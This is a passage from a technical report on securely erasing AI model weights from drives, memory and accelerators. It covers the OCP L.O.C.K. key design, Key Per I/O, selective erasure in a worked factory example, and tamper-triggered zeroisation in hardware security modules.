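The study tested password protection, not erase commands. It found that the MX100, MX200 and MX300 generated their keys with hardware randomness and stored them in a small separate flash chip without wear levelling. Replacing a key there should not have left stale copies, so a proper cryptographic erase may well have worked on these drives. The owners at risk were those whose drives went missing before they could erase them and those who treated losing the password as equivalent to erasing the drive.

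These flaws went unnoticed partly because compliance tests only check that a drive responds correctly to sequences of commands, so a drive that stores its key unprotected can pass. Manufacturers also had to invent their own ways of protecting keys, because TCG Opal, the main specification for self-encrypting drives, requires support for multiple passwords and ranges but gives no guidance on how to derive the keys.

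After the researchers reported the flaws, Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung updated two portable models but advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. Seagate said in a statement published by CERT/CC, which collects manufacturers' responses to reported vulnerabilities, that its Opal and enterprise self-encrypting drives had certified protections against the attacks. Buyers would have had difficulty checking any of these responses because the flaws were not visible from outside the drives.

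### How L.O.C.K. combines its keys

Cloud companies responded to this uncertainty by shredding drives. In *OCP L.O.C.K*, a presentation by engineers at Google and Microsoft, Huffman and Prewitt describe destruction as the default policy for drives leaving a data centre. They also show how a drive with the right key structure can still fail if an attacker can extract its secrets through debugging ports or by disturbing the chip's power or clock signals. They propose a single open design for managing keys that many manufacturers can use and outsiders can inspect.

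The design, called L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. OCP (2025) released version 1.0 in September. The controller of a L.O.C.K. drive includes Caliptra, an open-source security processor that manages the keys. The manufacturer supplies the drive firmware, which handles commands from the host, and the encryption engine, which encrypts data on its way to the flash.

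Several keys have to be present before the drive can decrypt anything:

| Key | Where it comes from | What becomes unreadable if it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Soft epoch key | Random value in flash | Everything on the drive |
| Hard epoch key | Random seed in fuses, combined with a secret unique to the device | Everything on the drive |
| Data protection key | The owner of the data | That owner's data |
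| Multi-party protection keys (optional) | Random values on the drive, each locked with an outside party's access key | Data that needs that party's consent |
| Media encryption key | Random, or calculated from the keys above | The data it encrypts |

The key management block combines them with a key derivation function. This is a one-way calculation that requires all of its inputs and does not reveal them in its output. Writing it as KDF and leaving out the labels, the steps are:

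- hard epoch key = KDF(fuse seed, device secret)
- epoch key = KDF(hard epoch key, soft epoch key)
- media key secret = KDF(epoch key, data protection key, any multi-party keys)

The media key secret then protects the media encryption key in one of two ways. The key management block can generate a random media encryption key and store it encrypted with the secret, or it can calculate the media encryption key from the secret each time. The second method suits the Key Per I/O standard, where the host supplies its own keys. With either method, destroying the soft epoch key or the fuse seed removes an input needed to calculate the secret, so one small erase disables every media encryption key on the drive.

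The multi-party keys could help an AI developer whose model runs on somebody else's server. The developer would keep an access key on its own key management server and send it to the drive to run the model. Before sending it, the developer would check the drive's certificate and encrypt the access key so that the key management block can read it but the host computer can't. The drive never stores the access key permanently, so it needs the key again after a power cycle.

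A thief who takes the drive while it is switched off would not have the access key. The developer could also destroy every copy of the access key to make its data on the drive unreadable, even if nobody can reach the drive. Chandramouli and colleagues list sanitisation among the uses of such external keys. However, a drive that is running and unlocked would still have the media encryption key in its encryption engine.

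### Keeping the media key away from drive firmware

OCP designed L.O.C.K. to withstand attackers with the resources of a nation state. The design assumes that these attackers can steal a drive, dismantle it and run any firmware on it, including firmware signed with a manufacturer's stolen signing key. They could therefore read any key that the drive's firmware can read.

Drive firmware therefore handles only wrapped keys. To make data available, it passes a wrapped media encryption key to the key management block, along with a label identifying which part of the drive the key is for. The block decrypts the key into a key vault, a set of hardware slots whose contents firmware cannot read. Hardware then copies the key from the vault directly into the encryption engine. Drive firmware receives only a report of whether the operation succeeded.

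A flaw in the key management block's firmware could also expose keys. The outer wrapping uses AES-GCM, a mode in which the hardware performs the same operation for encryption and decryption. Compromised firmware could therefore submit a wrapped key as ordinary data to encrypt and get the readable key back. To prevent this, OCP added an inner layer of encryption that uses a mode in which the hardware can distinguish the two operations. When the hardware decrypts this layer, it always sends the result to the vault.

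When the block first generates a random media encryption key, its own firmware briefly has access to the key, because the chip has no direct path from the random number generator to the AES hardware. Drive firmware doesn't have access even then.

### Carrying out an erase

A full erase combines a soft erase in flash with a hard erase in the fuses:

1. Drive firmware checks that whoever requested the erase has the authority to destroy the data.
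2. It zeroises the soft epoch key in flash and clears all media encryption keys from the encryption engine. The drive's contents are now cryptographically erased.
3. The controller destroys the fuse seed by blowing every bit in its slot.
4. The drive goes through a power cycle, which removes the old hard epoch key from the key vault. At startup the key management block finds no usable seed and refuses to load media encryption keys.
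5. The owner sends a fresh random number and asks for the state of the epoch keys. The block returns a signed statement that includes the number, so nobody can replay an old answer.

The controller can erase a seed stored in fuses by setting every bit to 1. A random 256-bit seed already has about 128 bits set to 1, and blowing the remaining fuses leaves the same result whatever the seed was. The controller can't change a blown fuse back to 0. Fuses also have no translation layer that could leave a stale copy in another slot. OCP considers it highly difficult to recover a secret from fuses erased this way. An attacker would have to find a physical difference between bits blown at the factory and bits blown during the erase. Testing real chips for such a difference would help check OCP's claim.

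OCP allows drive firmware to destroy the seed only after zeroising the soft epoch key. If power fails between the two steps, the drive has already completed the soft erase and lacks only the stronger protection that destroying the seed provides.

The signed statement gives better evidence about the hard epoch key than about the soft one. Drive firmware reports whether the soft epoch key exists, and the key management block copies that report into the statement. For the hard epoch key, code in the controller's read-only memory reports the state of the fuses during startup, before any replaceable firmware runs, so malicious firmware that loads later can't change the report. The statement also gives the number of hard erases remaining.

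According to *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025), a drive can use this mechanism to prove whether it contains user data, because it cannot write any while the epoch keys are missing. The proof depends on the drive following the design, since a signed statement about keys would not reveal a manufacturing mistake that let the drive write some data unencrypted. OCP expects each product to go through a separate security review, OCP S.A.F.E., to check that the manufacturer has integrated L.O.C.K. correctly. The Trusted Computing Group, which created Opal, is still developing the format of the statement. Chandramouli and colleagues list what counts as proof of sanitisation among the open questions for storage standards in general.

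### The limited supply of hard erases

A L.O.C.K. drive has 4 to 16 fuse slots for seeds, and the manufacturer chooses the number. Each hard erase uses up one slot. The drive must leave the factory with a seed already in place, so a drive with four slots can start again with a fresh seed three times. The fourth hard erase leaves it with no seed.

If a drive changed customers every three months and the operator performed a hard erase each time, four slots would last one year and sixteen would last four. The soft epoch key is in rewritable flash and has no comparable limit. A sensible policy would be to use soft erases between customers inside the data centre and save hard erases for drives about to leave it.

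Once the drive has used all its slots, its owner can keep it in service by switching it to a permanent mode. The controller blows one more fuse, and from then on the key management block calculates the hard epoch key from an all-zero seed. The key still differs between drives because the calculation also uses each device's unique secret. Data from before the switch stays unreadable because the seeds that protected it are gone.

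In permanent mode the hard epoch key can't change, so routine erasure depends entirely on the soft epoch key, which brings back the problems of erasing flash. An attacker who recovered an old soft epoch key from a stale page could load malicious firmware and use it to present that key to the key management block. If the attacker also had the wrapped media encryption key and the data owner's key, the block would unlock the old data. Any L.O.C.K. drive has the same weakness after a soft erase alone, but if the drive has slots left, its owner can remove the weakness with a hard erase. In permanent mode, the owner would have to destroy the device's unique secret, which means retiring the whole chip.

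Someone buying used drives should therefore ask how many hard erases remain. A drive in permanent mode may still be fine for public models or other low-value data, but is a poor choice for storing weights that a well-equipped laboratory might want.

### What the design leaves to manufacturers

L.O.C.K. removes drive firmware's access to the media encryption keys, but the firmware must still generate, store and zeroise the soft epoch key, and stop the drive from loading media encryption keys when the soft epoch key is missing. It must also assign keys to the correct address ranges and enforce the 256 TiB limit on data encrypted with one key. If it assigns keys incorrectly, a selective erase could remove the wrong customer's model or leave the intended one readable.

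Drive firmware also controls who may order an erase. An attacker who got past this check could destroy every model on the drive but could not read them. OCP does not try to stop someone with physical access from making data unavailable. Version 1.0 also doesn't define the commands a host would use to replace the epoch keys. Until another standard defines them, an operator with drives from several manufacturers may have to use a different procedure for each manufacturer.

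The evidence for finished products is thin. OCP's specification notes that nobody had implemented the firmware for the key management block when it was published. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft engineering blog post published a month later, describes L.O.C.K. as implemented in that version of Caliptra. The post credits Microsoft, Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm with developing it. OCP also says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products. None of these statements names a drive that customers can buy or reports a laboratory's attempt to recover data from a L.O.C.K. drive after a hard erase.

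## Erasing one memory region and keeping the rest

An owner often wants to erase only part of a drive, for example when one customer leaves a server that others still use, or when a model's licence expires on a machine that has to keep running. A device can erase one region and keep the rest only if that region has its own encryption key or its own erasable block of memory.

Suppose two models share a drive. If one key encrypts both, destroying that key erases both. If they are unencrypted and their pages share flash blocks, the firmware has to copy one model's pages elsewhere before it can erase the other's.

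Designers can meet the rule with separate encryption keys, which allow several items to share the same chips. Keys are small, so each model, customer or file can have its own, and the owner can add more after the device is in service. But the owner has to meet the conditions for cryptographic erase separately for every key.

The alternative is physically separate memory, such as a second drive, a flash chip with its own controller, or a bank of SRAM with its own power switch. The owner can erase or remove one memory without touching the rest. The designer has to choose the size of each memory in advance, and if one fills up, it can't use spare room in another. But physical separation works without encryption, so it suits chips that calculate inside their weight memory.

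### Ranges and namespaces on a drive

An ordinary self-encrypting drive generates its own media encryption keys and stores them in its permanent memory. In *Key Per IO*, Hibbard (2023) describes each key as covering a contiguous range of addresses or a namespace. According to a comparison by Cox (2015), drives that follow the Opal specification must support at least eight ranges, plus a global range for all remaining addresses. The host can erase one range by ordering the drive to replace that range's key, which makes the old contents unreadable while the other ranges keep working.

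Some drives with similar labels can't erase one region and keep the rest. Opalite and Pyrite, two simpler specifications from the same group, require only the global range. Pyrite also doesn't require encryption, and relies on the drive's ordinary erase commands.

The owner has to set up the ranges before writing any files, and each file has to stay inside its range. The owner can arrange this by giving each item its own disk partition. On a server with eight ranges, eight customers' adapters could each have their own key, but a ninth customer's adapter would have to share one.

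Namespaces are easier to manage because the host already treats each one as a separate disk. *TCG Storage Workgroup Status Update* (Nelogal and Chen, 2021) describes a 2019 addition to the specifications that ties key ranges to a particular namespace. Deleting a namespace is no substitute for replacing its key because, according to IBM's *Secure data deletion for NVMe drive*, detaching or deleting a namespace leaves the drive's encryption key in place.

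Until recently, NVMe's sanitize command covered only whole drives. Version 2.3 of the standard added a cryptographic erase for a single namespace, according to an August 2025 press release on Business Wire. A block erase would be harder to confine to one namespace because namespaces can share flash blocks. When the standard came out, heise online's *New NVMe specifications for AI, cloud, enterprise and client applications* gave no date for the first controllers with the new functions, so buyers should check specifically for this feature.

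In all of these designs the drive holds the keys, and the owner has to trust its firmware to destroy the right one. The Crucial MX100 shows that a drive can have separate ranges without protecting each one separately.

### Letting the host choose the key

Key Per I/O moves the keys out of the drive's control. The host supplies them and chooses one for each read or write. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Security Subsystem Class (SSC): Key Per I/O* (2023) describes a typical sequence:

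1. A key management server generates a media encryption key, and the host obtains a wrapped copy.
2. The host sends the wrapped key to the drive and assigns it to a numbered slot, called a key tag, in a particular namespace.
3. The drive unwraps the key using a key-encryption key that the owner installed earlier. It puts the result in a cache that loses its contents when the power goes off.
4. Each later read or write command includes a key tag, and the drive uses the key in that slot.

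NVM Express' *How to use an Encryption Key per IO* (2023) gives an example in which one namespace has a single key and another has two. A command with an invalid key tag fails.

The cache typically holds a few hundred to a few thousand keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per I/O Security Subsystem Class (SSC) Specification FAQ* (2024). The host can use more keys by swapping them in and out. For example, a server with 1,000 slots could give each of 5,000 adapters its own key, although it would have to reload some keys as customers came and went.

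An encryption key no longer has to cover a contiguous range of addresses. It can protect a single file, or one customer's data spread across many drives and mixed with other customers' data. If an operator has copied an adapter to 20 drives under the same key, destroying that key erases all 20 copies. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) gives the example of purging one person's data by deleting that person's key from the key server.

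The drive has separate commands for clearing one key from its cache and for clearing all of them. Neither deletes the key from the key manager, which could send it to the drive again. *Key Per IO* (Knight, 2022) therefore describes cryptographic erase as deleting the key from both the key manager and the drive. A power cut also clears the cache, which protects a stolen drive, but the data isn't permanently erased while a copy of the key exists elsewhere.

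The key-encryption keys normally stay on the drive when power is cut. Someone who had recorded a wrapped key on its way to the drive could unwrap it by extracting the matching key-encryption key, so the owner should also erase the key-encryption keys before disposing of the drive. If the host generates keys itself instead of using a key server, its memory may also contain readable keys.

*Fine Grain Encryption Using Key Per IO* (Hategekimana, 2023) distinguishes systems where tenants control the keys from those where the storage platform does. A customer with its own key server can erase its adapter without the operator's help, provided the operator hasn't kept a copy of the key. If the platform runs the key server, the customer has to take the operator's word for the deletion.

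The multi-party keys described for L.O.C.K. are another way to give an outside party control, and they also work on drives that generate their own media encryption keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) made this idea a published standard in April.

### The conflict with Common Criteria

With Key Per I/O, a drive's owner cannot protect the data by destroying the drive's copies of an injected key if anyone has kept a copy elsewhere. L.O.C.K. avoids this by conditioning the injected key, which means combining it with the epoch keys that the drive can destroy.

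However, OCP says that the drive encryption requirements in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, do not allow a drive to condition an injected key. A manufacturer that wants a L.O.C.K. drive to meet these requirements therefore has to leave out Key Per I/O.

The newer version 3.0 text of Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Full Drive Encryption*, dated 3 March 2026, does not appear to remove the conflict. It allows three sources for a data key: the drive can generate the key, accept one from a random number generator in its environment, or accept a wrapped key. The text does not mention mixing in a secret from the device for any of these options.

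The rule makes it easier for evaluators to trace every data key to an approved random number generator. But a sound key derivation function does not weaken a random key, and forbidding this step leaves the drive unable to perform cryptographic erase on its own. For drives that hold model weights, that loss seems to outweigh the benefit. An owner who needs both Key Per I/O and Common Criteria compliance must either rely on the key server to delete keys properly or erase the flash directly at retirement.

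### A new key at every restart

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too large for a phone or laptop. Each server encrypts its data volume with a key that the server's security processor generates at startup and never saves. Restarting the server therefore makes everything previously written to that volume unreadable.

This method suits swap files, temporary files and crash dumps because nobody has to list the files to erase. The operating system has to survive the restart, so it can't depend on the discarded key. Neither can any model that the server needs to reload without downloading it again.

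The method only works when the server restarts, so a server that runs for a month can accumulate a month of leftover data. Operators of other systems can apply the idea more narrowly, for instance by having Linux encrypt its swap space with a new random key at each startup.

### Separate keys in working memory

Some processors also encrypt DRAM. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using keys that ordinary software cannot read. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX give each protected virtual machine its own key. An optional feature of Arm's architecture lets each realm (Arm's term for a protected virtual machine) have a separate encryption context.

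When a virtual machine shuts down, the processor can discard that machine's encryption key. Any data the machine left in DRAM is then unreadable ciphertext, while the host and the other virtual machines keep using their own keys. The system also has to flush the processor's caches before it reuses the key slot, because those caches contain readable data.

The key covers the whole virtual machine, so an operator who wants to erase a base model and keep its adapter running has to put them in different virtual machines. That is rarely practical, because the two have to work together. Virtual machines also share some memory with the host for input and output, and their keys do not protect this shared memory. If the operating system inside the virtual machine moves weights to a swap file, the processor decrypts them first, and only disk encryption can protect that copy.

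Memory encryption also has known weaknesses against attackers with physical access. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* cites two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, as evidence that someone with access to the memory bus can extract secrets from a running system. Discarding a key afterwards does not protect secrets that have already been extracted.

Compute Express Link (CXL) lets a server add memory on a separate device with its own controller. The CXL specification includes commands that sanitise a chosen range of addresses on such a device while the rest of its memory stays in use. The host must correctly translate the model's location into the device's own addresses, because the controller has no record of which model or customer the data belongs to. These commands do not erase copies in the host's own DRAM or on a drive.

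A small device's processor may have a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world for sensitive tasks. Thistle, which sells security software for edge devices, describes a design that uses TrustZone, Arm's version of this split. The decryption key stays in the secure world, where a small program decrypts the model and writes it to a buffer in the main operating system's kernel. The kernel lets only programs with a valid signature read the buffer.

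Destroying the key in this design prevents the device from decrypting the model again but leaves the readable weights in the buffer. Thistle's description covers access to the buffer but does not mention wiping it. The program that runs the model may also copy the weights as it loads them. A manufacturer using a design like this should have the kernel overwrite the buffer when the program closes and check what the program leaves behind. Thistle also warns that an attacker with high privileges could bypass its signature check unless the rest of the system is locked down.

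### Encryption of accelerator memory

Separate keys would be especially useful in HBM, which holds most of the readable weights while a large model runs. Semiconductor Engineering recommends giving each tenant or job its own key for accelerator memory. The accelerator discards the key when the job ends, so the next job can't decrypt any data left behind.

The article presents this as more efficient than scrubbing all of the memory, but the time saved may be small. Overwriting 80 GB takes about 27 milliseconds at 3 TB per second, roughly the memory bandwidth of a recent accelerator. Reliability is a stronger argument, because scrubbing requires working software that reaches every address, whereas a key held only in the processor's own volatile memory can be gone soon after a power cut.

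These are recommendations for future designs, and current accelerators may not follow them. Semiconductor Engineering's commercial example is NVIDIA. The article lists secure boot, attestation, device certificates and encrypted links to the host processor as features of NVIDIA's accelerators, but does not list encrypted HBM. In the general scheme it describes, the accelerator decrypts data into its own memory and encrypts it again when it leaves. The article treats reading HBM directly as impractical for an attacker, which may explain why designers have put more effort into protecting the links.

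A label such as "confidential computing" does not guarantee that HBM is encrypted. Buyers should ask the manufacturer whether each tenant has a separate key and when the accelerator replaces it. If one key covers the entire chip and changes only at reset, an operator can use it to erase all of the HBM but not a single tenant's region. Without per-tenant keys, the operator has to scrub the memory between tenants or give each tenant a whole accelerator.

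### A worked example

Suppose a computer that inspects products on a factory line stores a licensed base model with 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each. It also stores an adapter that the factory trained on pictures of its own products. The licence for the base model is about to expire, and the factory wants to keep everything else.

| Item | Location | Key | Who may order its erasure | After erasing only the base model |
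|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Separate boot chip | None, but the device checks its signature | Manufacturer | Still runs |
| Base model | Drive, range 1 | Base key | Licensor or factory | Unreadable |
| Adapter | Drive, range 2 | Adapter key | Factory | Readable, but needs a base model |
| User data | Drive, range 3 | User key | Factory | Readable |
| Incident log | Drive, range 4 | Log key | Factory, with an auditor's consent | Readable |

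A security chip holds a device key that wraps the four other keys. Erasing the base model might go as follows:

1. The device hands inspection over to human staff and records in the log that an erasure is starting.
2. It destroys every copy of the base key, including the one in the drive's encryption engine. The licensor stops its key server from issuing the key to this device again.
3. It stops the model and overwrites the host and accelerator memory that the model used.
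4. It deletes any files made from the base model, erases their keys where they have their own, and restarts.
5. It checks that the base model no longer opens and that the other three items do, then records the result.

The key is erased before the working memory because the key would survive a power cut. If the power fails after step 2, the device can't load the model again when it restarts.

Several copies of the licensed model could survive this step, which is meant to erase that model and nothing else. A swap file, probably in the range that the user key protects, may contain parts of the base model. The same range may contain a compiled engine, possibly compressed to 4 GB, which a search for files matching the original would miss. The operating system's file cache may also hold parts of the model until the restart.

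A merged adapter is easier to overlook. Many adapters use low-rank adaptation. For a table of base weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, training produces two much smaller tables, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*). The device runs the model with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, *W* has about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together have 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. The separate adapter therefore contains far too little information to reconstruct the base model.

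Software often merges the adapter, *BA*, into the base weights, *W*, to make the model run faster, and saves the result as a new file, *M* = *W* + *BA*. This file is a complete working model, even though it may be labelled as the customer's adapter and encrypted with the adapter key. Anyone who also has the original adapter can recover the base weights, apart from rounding errors, by calculating *W* = *M* − *BA*. The factory has to delete the merged file and keep only *B* and *A*.

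The shared device key remains a problem if a stale flash page still holds an old wrapped copy of the base key. A total erase would destroy the device key and make that copy useless. A selective erase has to keep the device key because the adapter, user data and log depend on it, so the device key can still unwrap the old copy.

The device can avoid this by replacing its device key whenever it erases an item. It generates a new device key, uses it to wrap the three surviving keys, checks that they open, and only then destroys the old device key. Nothing can then open old wrapped copies of the base key. The device rewrites only the three short keys, not the data they protect. Boneh and Lipton's master keys for backup tapes worked in a similar way. The security chip must be able to erase the old device key without leaving stale copies of it.

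Some devices calculate each key from the device key and a fixed label instead of storing it. Deleting the base key achieves nothing on such a device, because the firmware can calculate the same key again. The designer can fix this by including a random value that belongs only to the base model:

base key = KDF(device key, random value)

Destroying the random value then erases the base model without affecting the other items, as long as no copy of the value or the base key remains.

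### When to erase selectively

Selective erasure saves work when the device will stay in service. After a total erasure, a technician might have to set up every key and account again, which is expensive for a company with a thousand devices in the field. When selective erasure removes the base model, the factory can install a new one, although an adapter trained for the old model may not work well with it.

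Selective erasure can also preserve evidence. If someone has misused the device, the incident log may show when and how. If the log were erased with everything else, an insider could hide a theft by triggering the erasure. Some devices also have to keep running for safety. For example, the firmware on a robot arm must be able to stop the arm even if the model that plans its movements has been erased.

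Selective erasure requires the owner to know where every copy is, as the factory example shows. It also requires more testing, because four separately encrypted items can be in 16 combinations of erased and intact, and the firmware has to behave safely in each one. Every item needs rules about who may erase it, and a mistake in those rules could let one customer destroy another's model.

Selective erasure is therefore best for events such as an expired licence or a departing customer, where the device stays in trusted hands. If the owner later finds a leftover compiled engine, they can still delete it. Total erasure is safer when a device is leaving for good or an attacker already has it, because the owner may not be able to delete anything later.

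Careful design can reduce what a device loses in a total erasure. Firmware contains no secret that the device has to destroy, so it can stay on its own chip. The device can encrypt its incident log with an auditor's public key and store it outside the drive's encrypted ranges. The matching private key never enters the device, so the device can add entries that only the auditor can read. The device could then destroy every secret key it holds, still stop its machinery safely, and leave the log intact.

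## Erasure triggered by tampering

When an attacker opens a device, the device has to detect the attack and erase its own secrets without an order from its owner, possibly after losing external power. Makers of hardware security modules have worked on this problem for decades, so most of the evidence comes from devices that protect keys. An AI server adds a difficulty because it also holds readable weights in memory far larger than any inside a security module.

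Sensors measure the state of the enclosure and its surroundings, and a monitor circuit compares their readings with set limits. The circuit switches to a battery when the main power is off. If a reading crosses a limit, the circuit either pauses the device or erases its secrets. After an erasure, the device should stay locked so that nobody loads new secrets into hardware that an attacker may have altered.

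### Sensors

The main sensor is usually a mesh of thin conductors around the protected parts. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes the mesh around a computer on a card that IBM began selling in 1997. IBM wrapped the protected electronics in several layers of flexible mesh and embedded the package in a solid filler. A circuit monitors the mesh for breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and contact between layers. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the filler, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly cut through the filler without damaging them. The cable to the host computer leaves through a fold in the mesh, because a standard connector would have needed a hole.

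Some attacks never touch the mesh, so designers add other sensors.

| Sensor | What it can detect | Harmless causes of the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Drilling or cutting through the enclosure | Rough handling |
| Light | An open case | An authorised repair |
| Temperature | Chilling that would preserve memory, or overheating | Winter transport, a failed fan |
| Voltage | A supply pushed out of range to cause errors | A power surge, an old battery |
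| Clock | Missing or extra pulses that disrupt the processor | A faulty oscillator |
| Motion | Removal from a rack | Maintenance, an earthquake |
| Radio | Objects entering the case or parts moving inside it | A loose cable |

IBM's card also had a sensor for ionising radiation, which can make SRAM keep its data. The card generated its clock signals internally to defend against clock attacks.

Radio sensing could detect tampering across a whole computer. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes monitoring how radio signals travel inside the case, since a foreign object changes their path. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II* of a report on security hardware for AI accelerators that researchers had tested the prototype only with metal probes. Its sensitivity to other materials is therefore uncertain.

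### Keys in battery-backed memory

A tamper-responding device normally keeps its most important keys in a small SRAM with its own battery. Flash would need no battery, but the tamper monitor can erase SRAM much faster by cutting its power.

Smith and Weingart's circuit erases the SRAM by connecting its power line to ground. It also electrically isolates the data, address and control lines, because current through them could keep the memory powered. Then it holds the rest of the device in reset. The erasure doesn't rely on the main processor, which an attacker may already have disabled.

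The card's flash keeps its contents during a tamper response, so any secret stored there has to be encrypted with a key in the SRAM. Erasing that key then cryptographically erases the secret. Smith and Weingart point out that the card can use the same method to extend its protected storage to the host's file system.

Cryptech, an open-source project, chose a similar layout. The diagram in *hsm board* shows a memory of about 1,024 bits for the master key, which encrypts the device's other stored keys. A tamper-detection circuit with its own small microcontroller erases that memory. The board also has a temperature sensor and an accelerometer.

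### The race between erasure and attacker

The table shows the time and energy needed to erase the 140 GB example model and to erase only its key. It assumes the drive draws 10 watts, the key circuit 10 milliwatts, and the accelerator 1,200 watts, which is the heat output Petrie and Aarne give for NVIDIA's B200. The time for erasing the key is the upper limit IBM gives for clearing key memory in its current card.

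| What the device erases | Speed | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB in flash | 3 GB per second | 47 seconds | 470 joules |
| 140 GB in HBM | 3 TB per second | 0.047 seconds | 56 joules |
| 32-byte key in SRAM | A few writes | Under 0.001 seconds | Under 0.00001 joules |

A typical coin cell stores about 2,400 joules, which is more energy than any row in the table requires, but it delivers only tens of milliwatts, so it can run only the key circuit. A phone-sized battery could power the drive for 47 seconds, but an attacker could disconnect the battery or remove the flash chips in that time. Erasing whole blocks can be faster than overwriting them because several chips can work at once, but it still takes much longer than clearing a key.

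Overwriting HBM leaves less time to spare. If the model is split evenly between two accelerators, each can overwrite its 70 GB in about 23 milliseconds. A server's power supply typically keeps its output steady for 10 to 20 milliseconds after the mains fails, so power could run out before the overwrite finishes. Extra capacitors could cover the difference, but they would have to supply more than a kilowatt to each accelerator, and the accelerator's memory controller would have to keep working throughout.

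A sensible design would destroy the key immediately, then stop the model and overwrite the readable weights in HBM for as long as power lasts. If power fails before the overwrite finishes, the remaining weights may be recoverable, depending on how quickly the memory loses its contents.

### How IBM's current card responds

IBM's latest secure coprocessor, the 4770, has two levels of response. IBM (2023) lists the limits in the card's security policy, a public document written for its certification:

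| Condition | Card pauses and keeps its keys | Card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 0°C | Below −38°C |
| Heat | Above 83°C | Above 90°C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | No pause listed | Below 2.4 V |

In IBM's terms, a pause is a "soft tamper". The card holds itself in reset until conditions return to normal. A breach of the mesh or an abnormally fast temperature change causes a "hard tamper", as do the conditions in the right-hand column. The sequence is then:

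1. The tamper controller clears the battery-backed key memory in less than a millisecond, overwriting it with zeros or random values. The card's firmware takes no part in this.
2. The hardware also clears the card's working memory and the buffers it uses for communication.
3. The encrypted private keys remain in flash, but the key that would decrypt them has gone.
4. The startup program cannot finish without the erased secrets, so the card never works again.

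Owners can also trigger the response themselves. The older 4764 came with a jumper wire that a user could remove before sending the card away for repair, which disconnected the battery and erased the secrets. The 4767 has a software command with the same effect. According to IBM (2023), each command works only on particular cards and IBM has to help create it, which prevents one leaked command from destroying every card a customer owns. On the 4770, erasing the persistent keys requires starting a hard tamper, so the owner loses the hardware as well.

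### Choosing which regions to erase

The 4770 can serve several customers in separate domains, each with its own keys and administrators. An administrator can erase one domain by command without stopping the others. The 4767 lets authorised officers clear either the application's data alone or both the application's and the operating system's data. If a card is tampered with, however, the hardware erases the secrets for the whole card. This is consistent with the earlier argument for erasing everything once an attacker has the device.

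Other manufacturers let the owner decide how severe the response should be. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, the company's Luna modules always halt and deactivate their partitions after card removal or an abnormal temperature or voltage, but they decommission themselves only if the owner has enabled that setting. After decommissioning, Thales says, the owner has to clear the tamper condition, recreate the partitions and restore their contents from a backup. Leaving the setting off makes the device easier to recover, but protecting the keys then depends on its other defences. There is little reason to leave it off on a server whose model can be downloaded again.

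Smaller devices may use a microcontroller as the monitor. Some microcontrollers for payment terminals and meters have tamper inputs connected to battery-backed registers. The designer can choose which inputs are active and, on some models, which registers, memories and key stores the hardware clears. The cleared regions have to include every place that might hold a key, such as the encryption engine and any SRAM used as a temporary buffer. The hardware will not clear a region the designer left out, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

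In the factory computer described earlier, the microcontroller could hold just the device key, and clearing that key would make all four encrypted items unreadable. But the microcontroller can clear only its own memory, so it must also directly signal the main processor or accelerator to start overwriting the readable weights there.

### Finishing an interrupted erasure

Some devices have no battery and store their secrets in flash inside the chip. They can't count on finishing an erasure before the power fails, so they need to record that one has started. Microchip does this in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* describes the following procedure:

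1. The chip receives a request from the customer's own circuits or through one of two external connections.
2. Its system controller sets a flag in permanent memory to show that zeroisation is in progress.
3. The controller erases and reprograms the flash several times to reduce any remaining traces to undetectable levels.
4. It checks the result. If the check fails, it repeats the procedure until the check passes.
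5. It clears the flag and makes a certificate available. As with L.O.C.K., the owner sends a fresh challenge when reading it.

The controller checks the flag whenever the chip starts. If an attacker cuts the power during erasure, the controller resumes or restarts it at the next startup, before the chip can do anything else. A worn-out cell might keep the check from ever passing, which would leave the chip unusable for both the attacker and the owner.

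An attacker with a laboratory might leave the chip off and try to read its flash directly, and restarting the erasure procedure offers no protection against that. A designer can reduce the risk by erasing the most important key first, before the power is likely to fail.

The customer's circuits can request erasure, so tamper sensors connected to them can trigger it. The process could also be used at retirement, because it produces a certificate that an outsider can check as evidence. The certificate covers memory inside the FPGA but not an AI model on a separate drive.

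### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules and is based on ISO/IEC 19790. It has four security levels. atsec's *FIPS 140 3 overview 1* (2019) and AMD's *Physical Security* give the main physical requirements:

| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering |
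| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection against direct probing, and detection and response for covers and doors; numbered or otherwise identifiable seals; protection against, or testing under, abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

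Levels 1 and 2 don't require automatic erasure. A company could buy a drive with a Level 2 certificate and find a broken seal only after a thief had copied its keys. At Level 3, opening a door has to trigger a response, but an attacker might drill through a wall that has no sensors. Level 4 addresses this by requiring a tamper-detecting envelope around the whole device.

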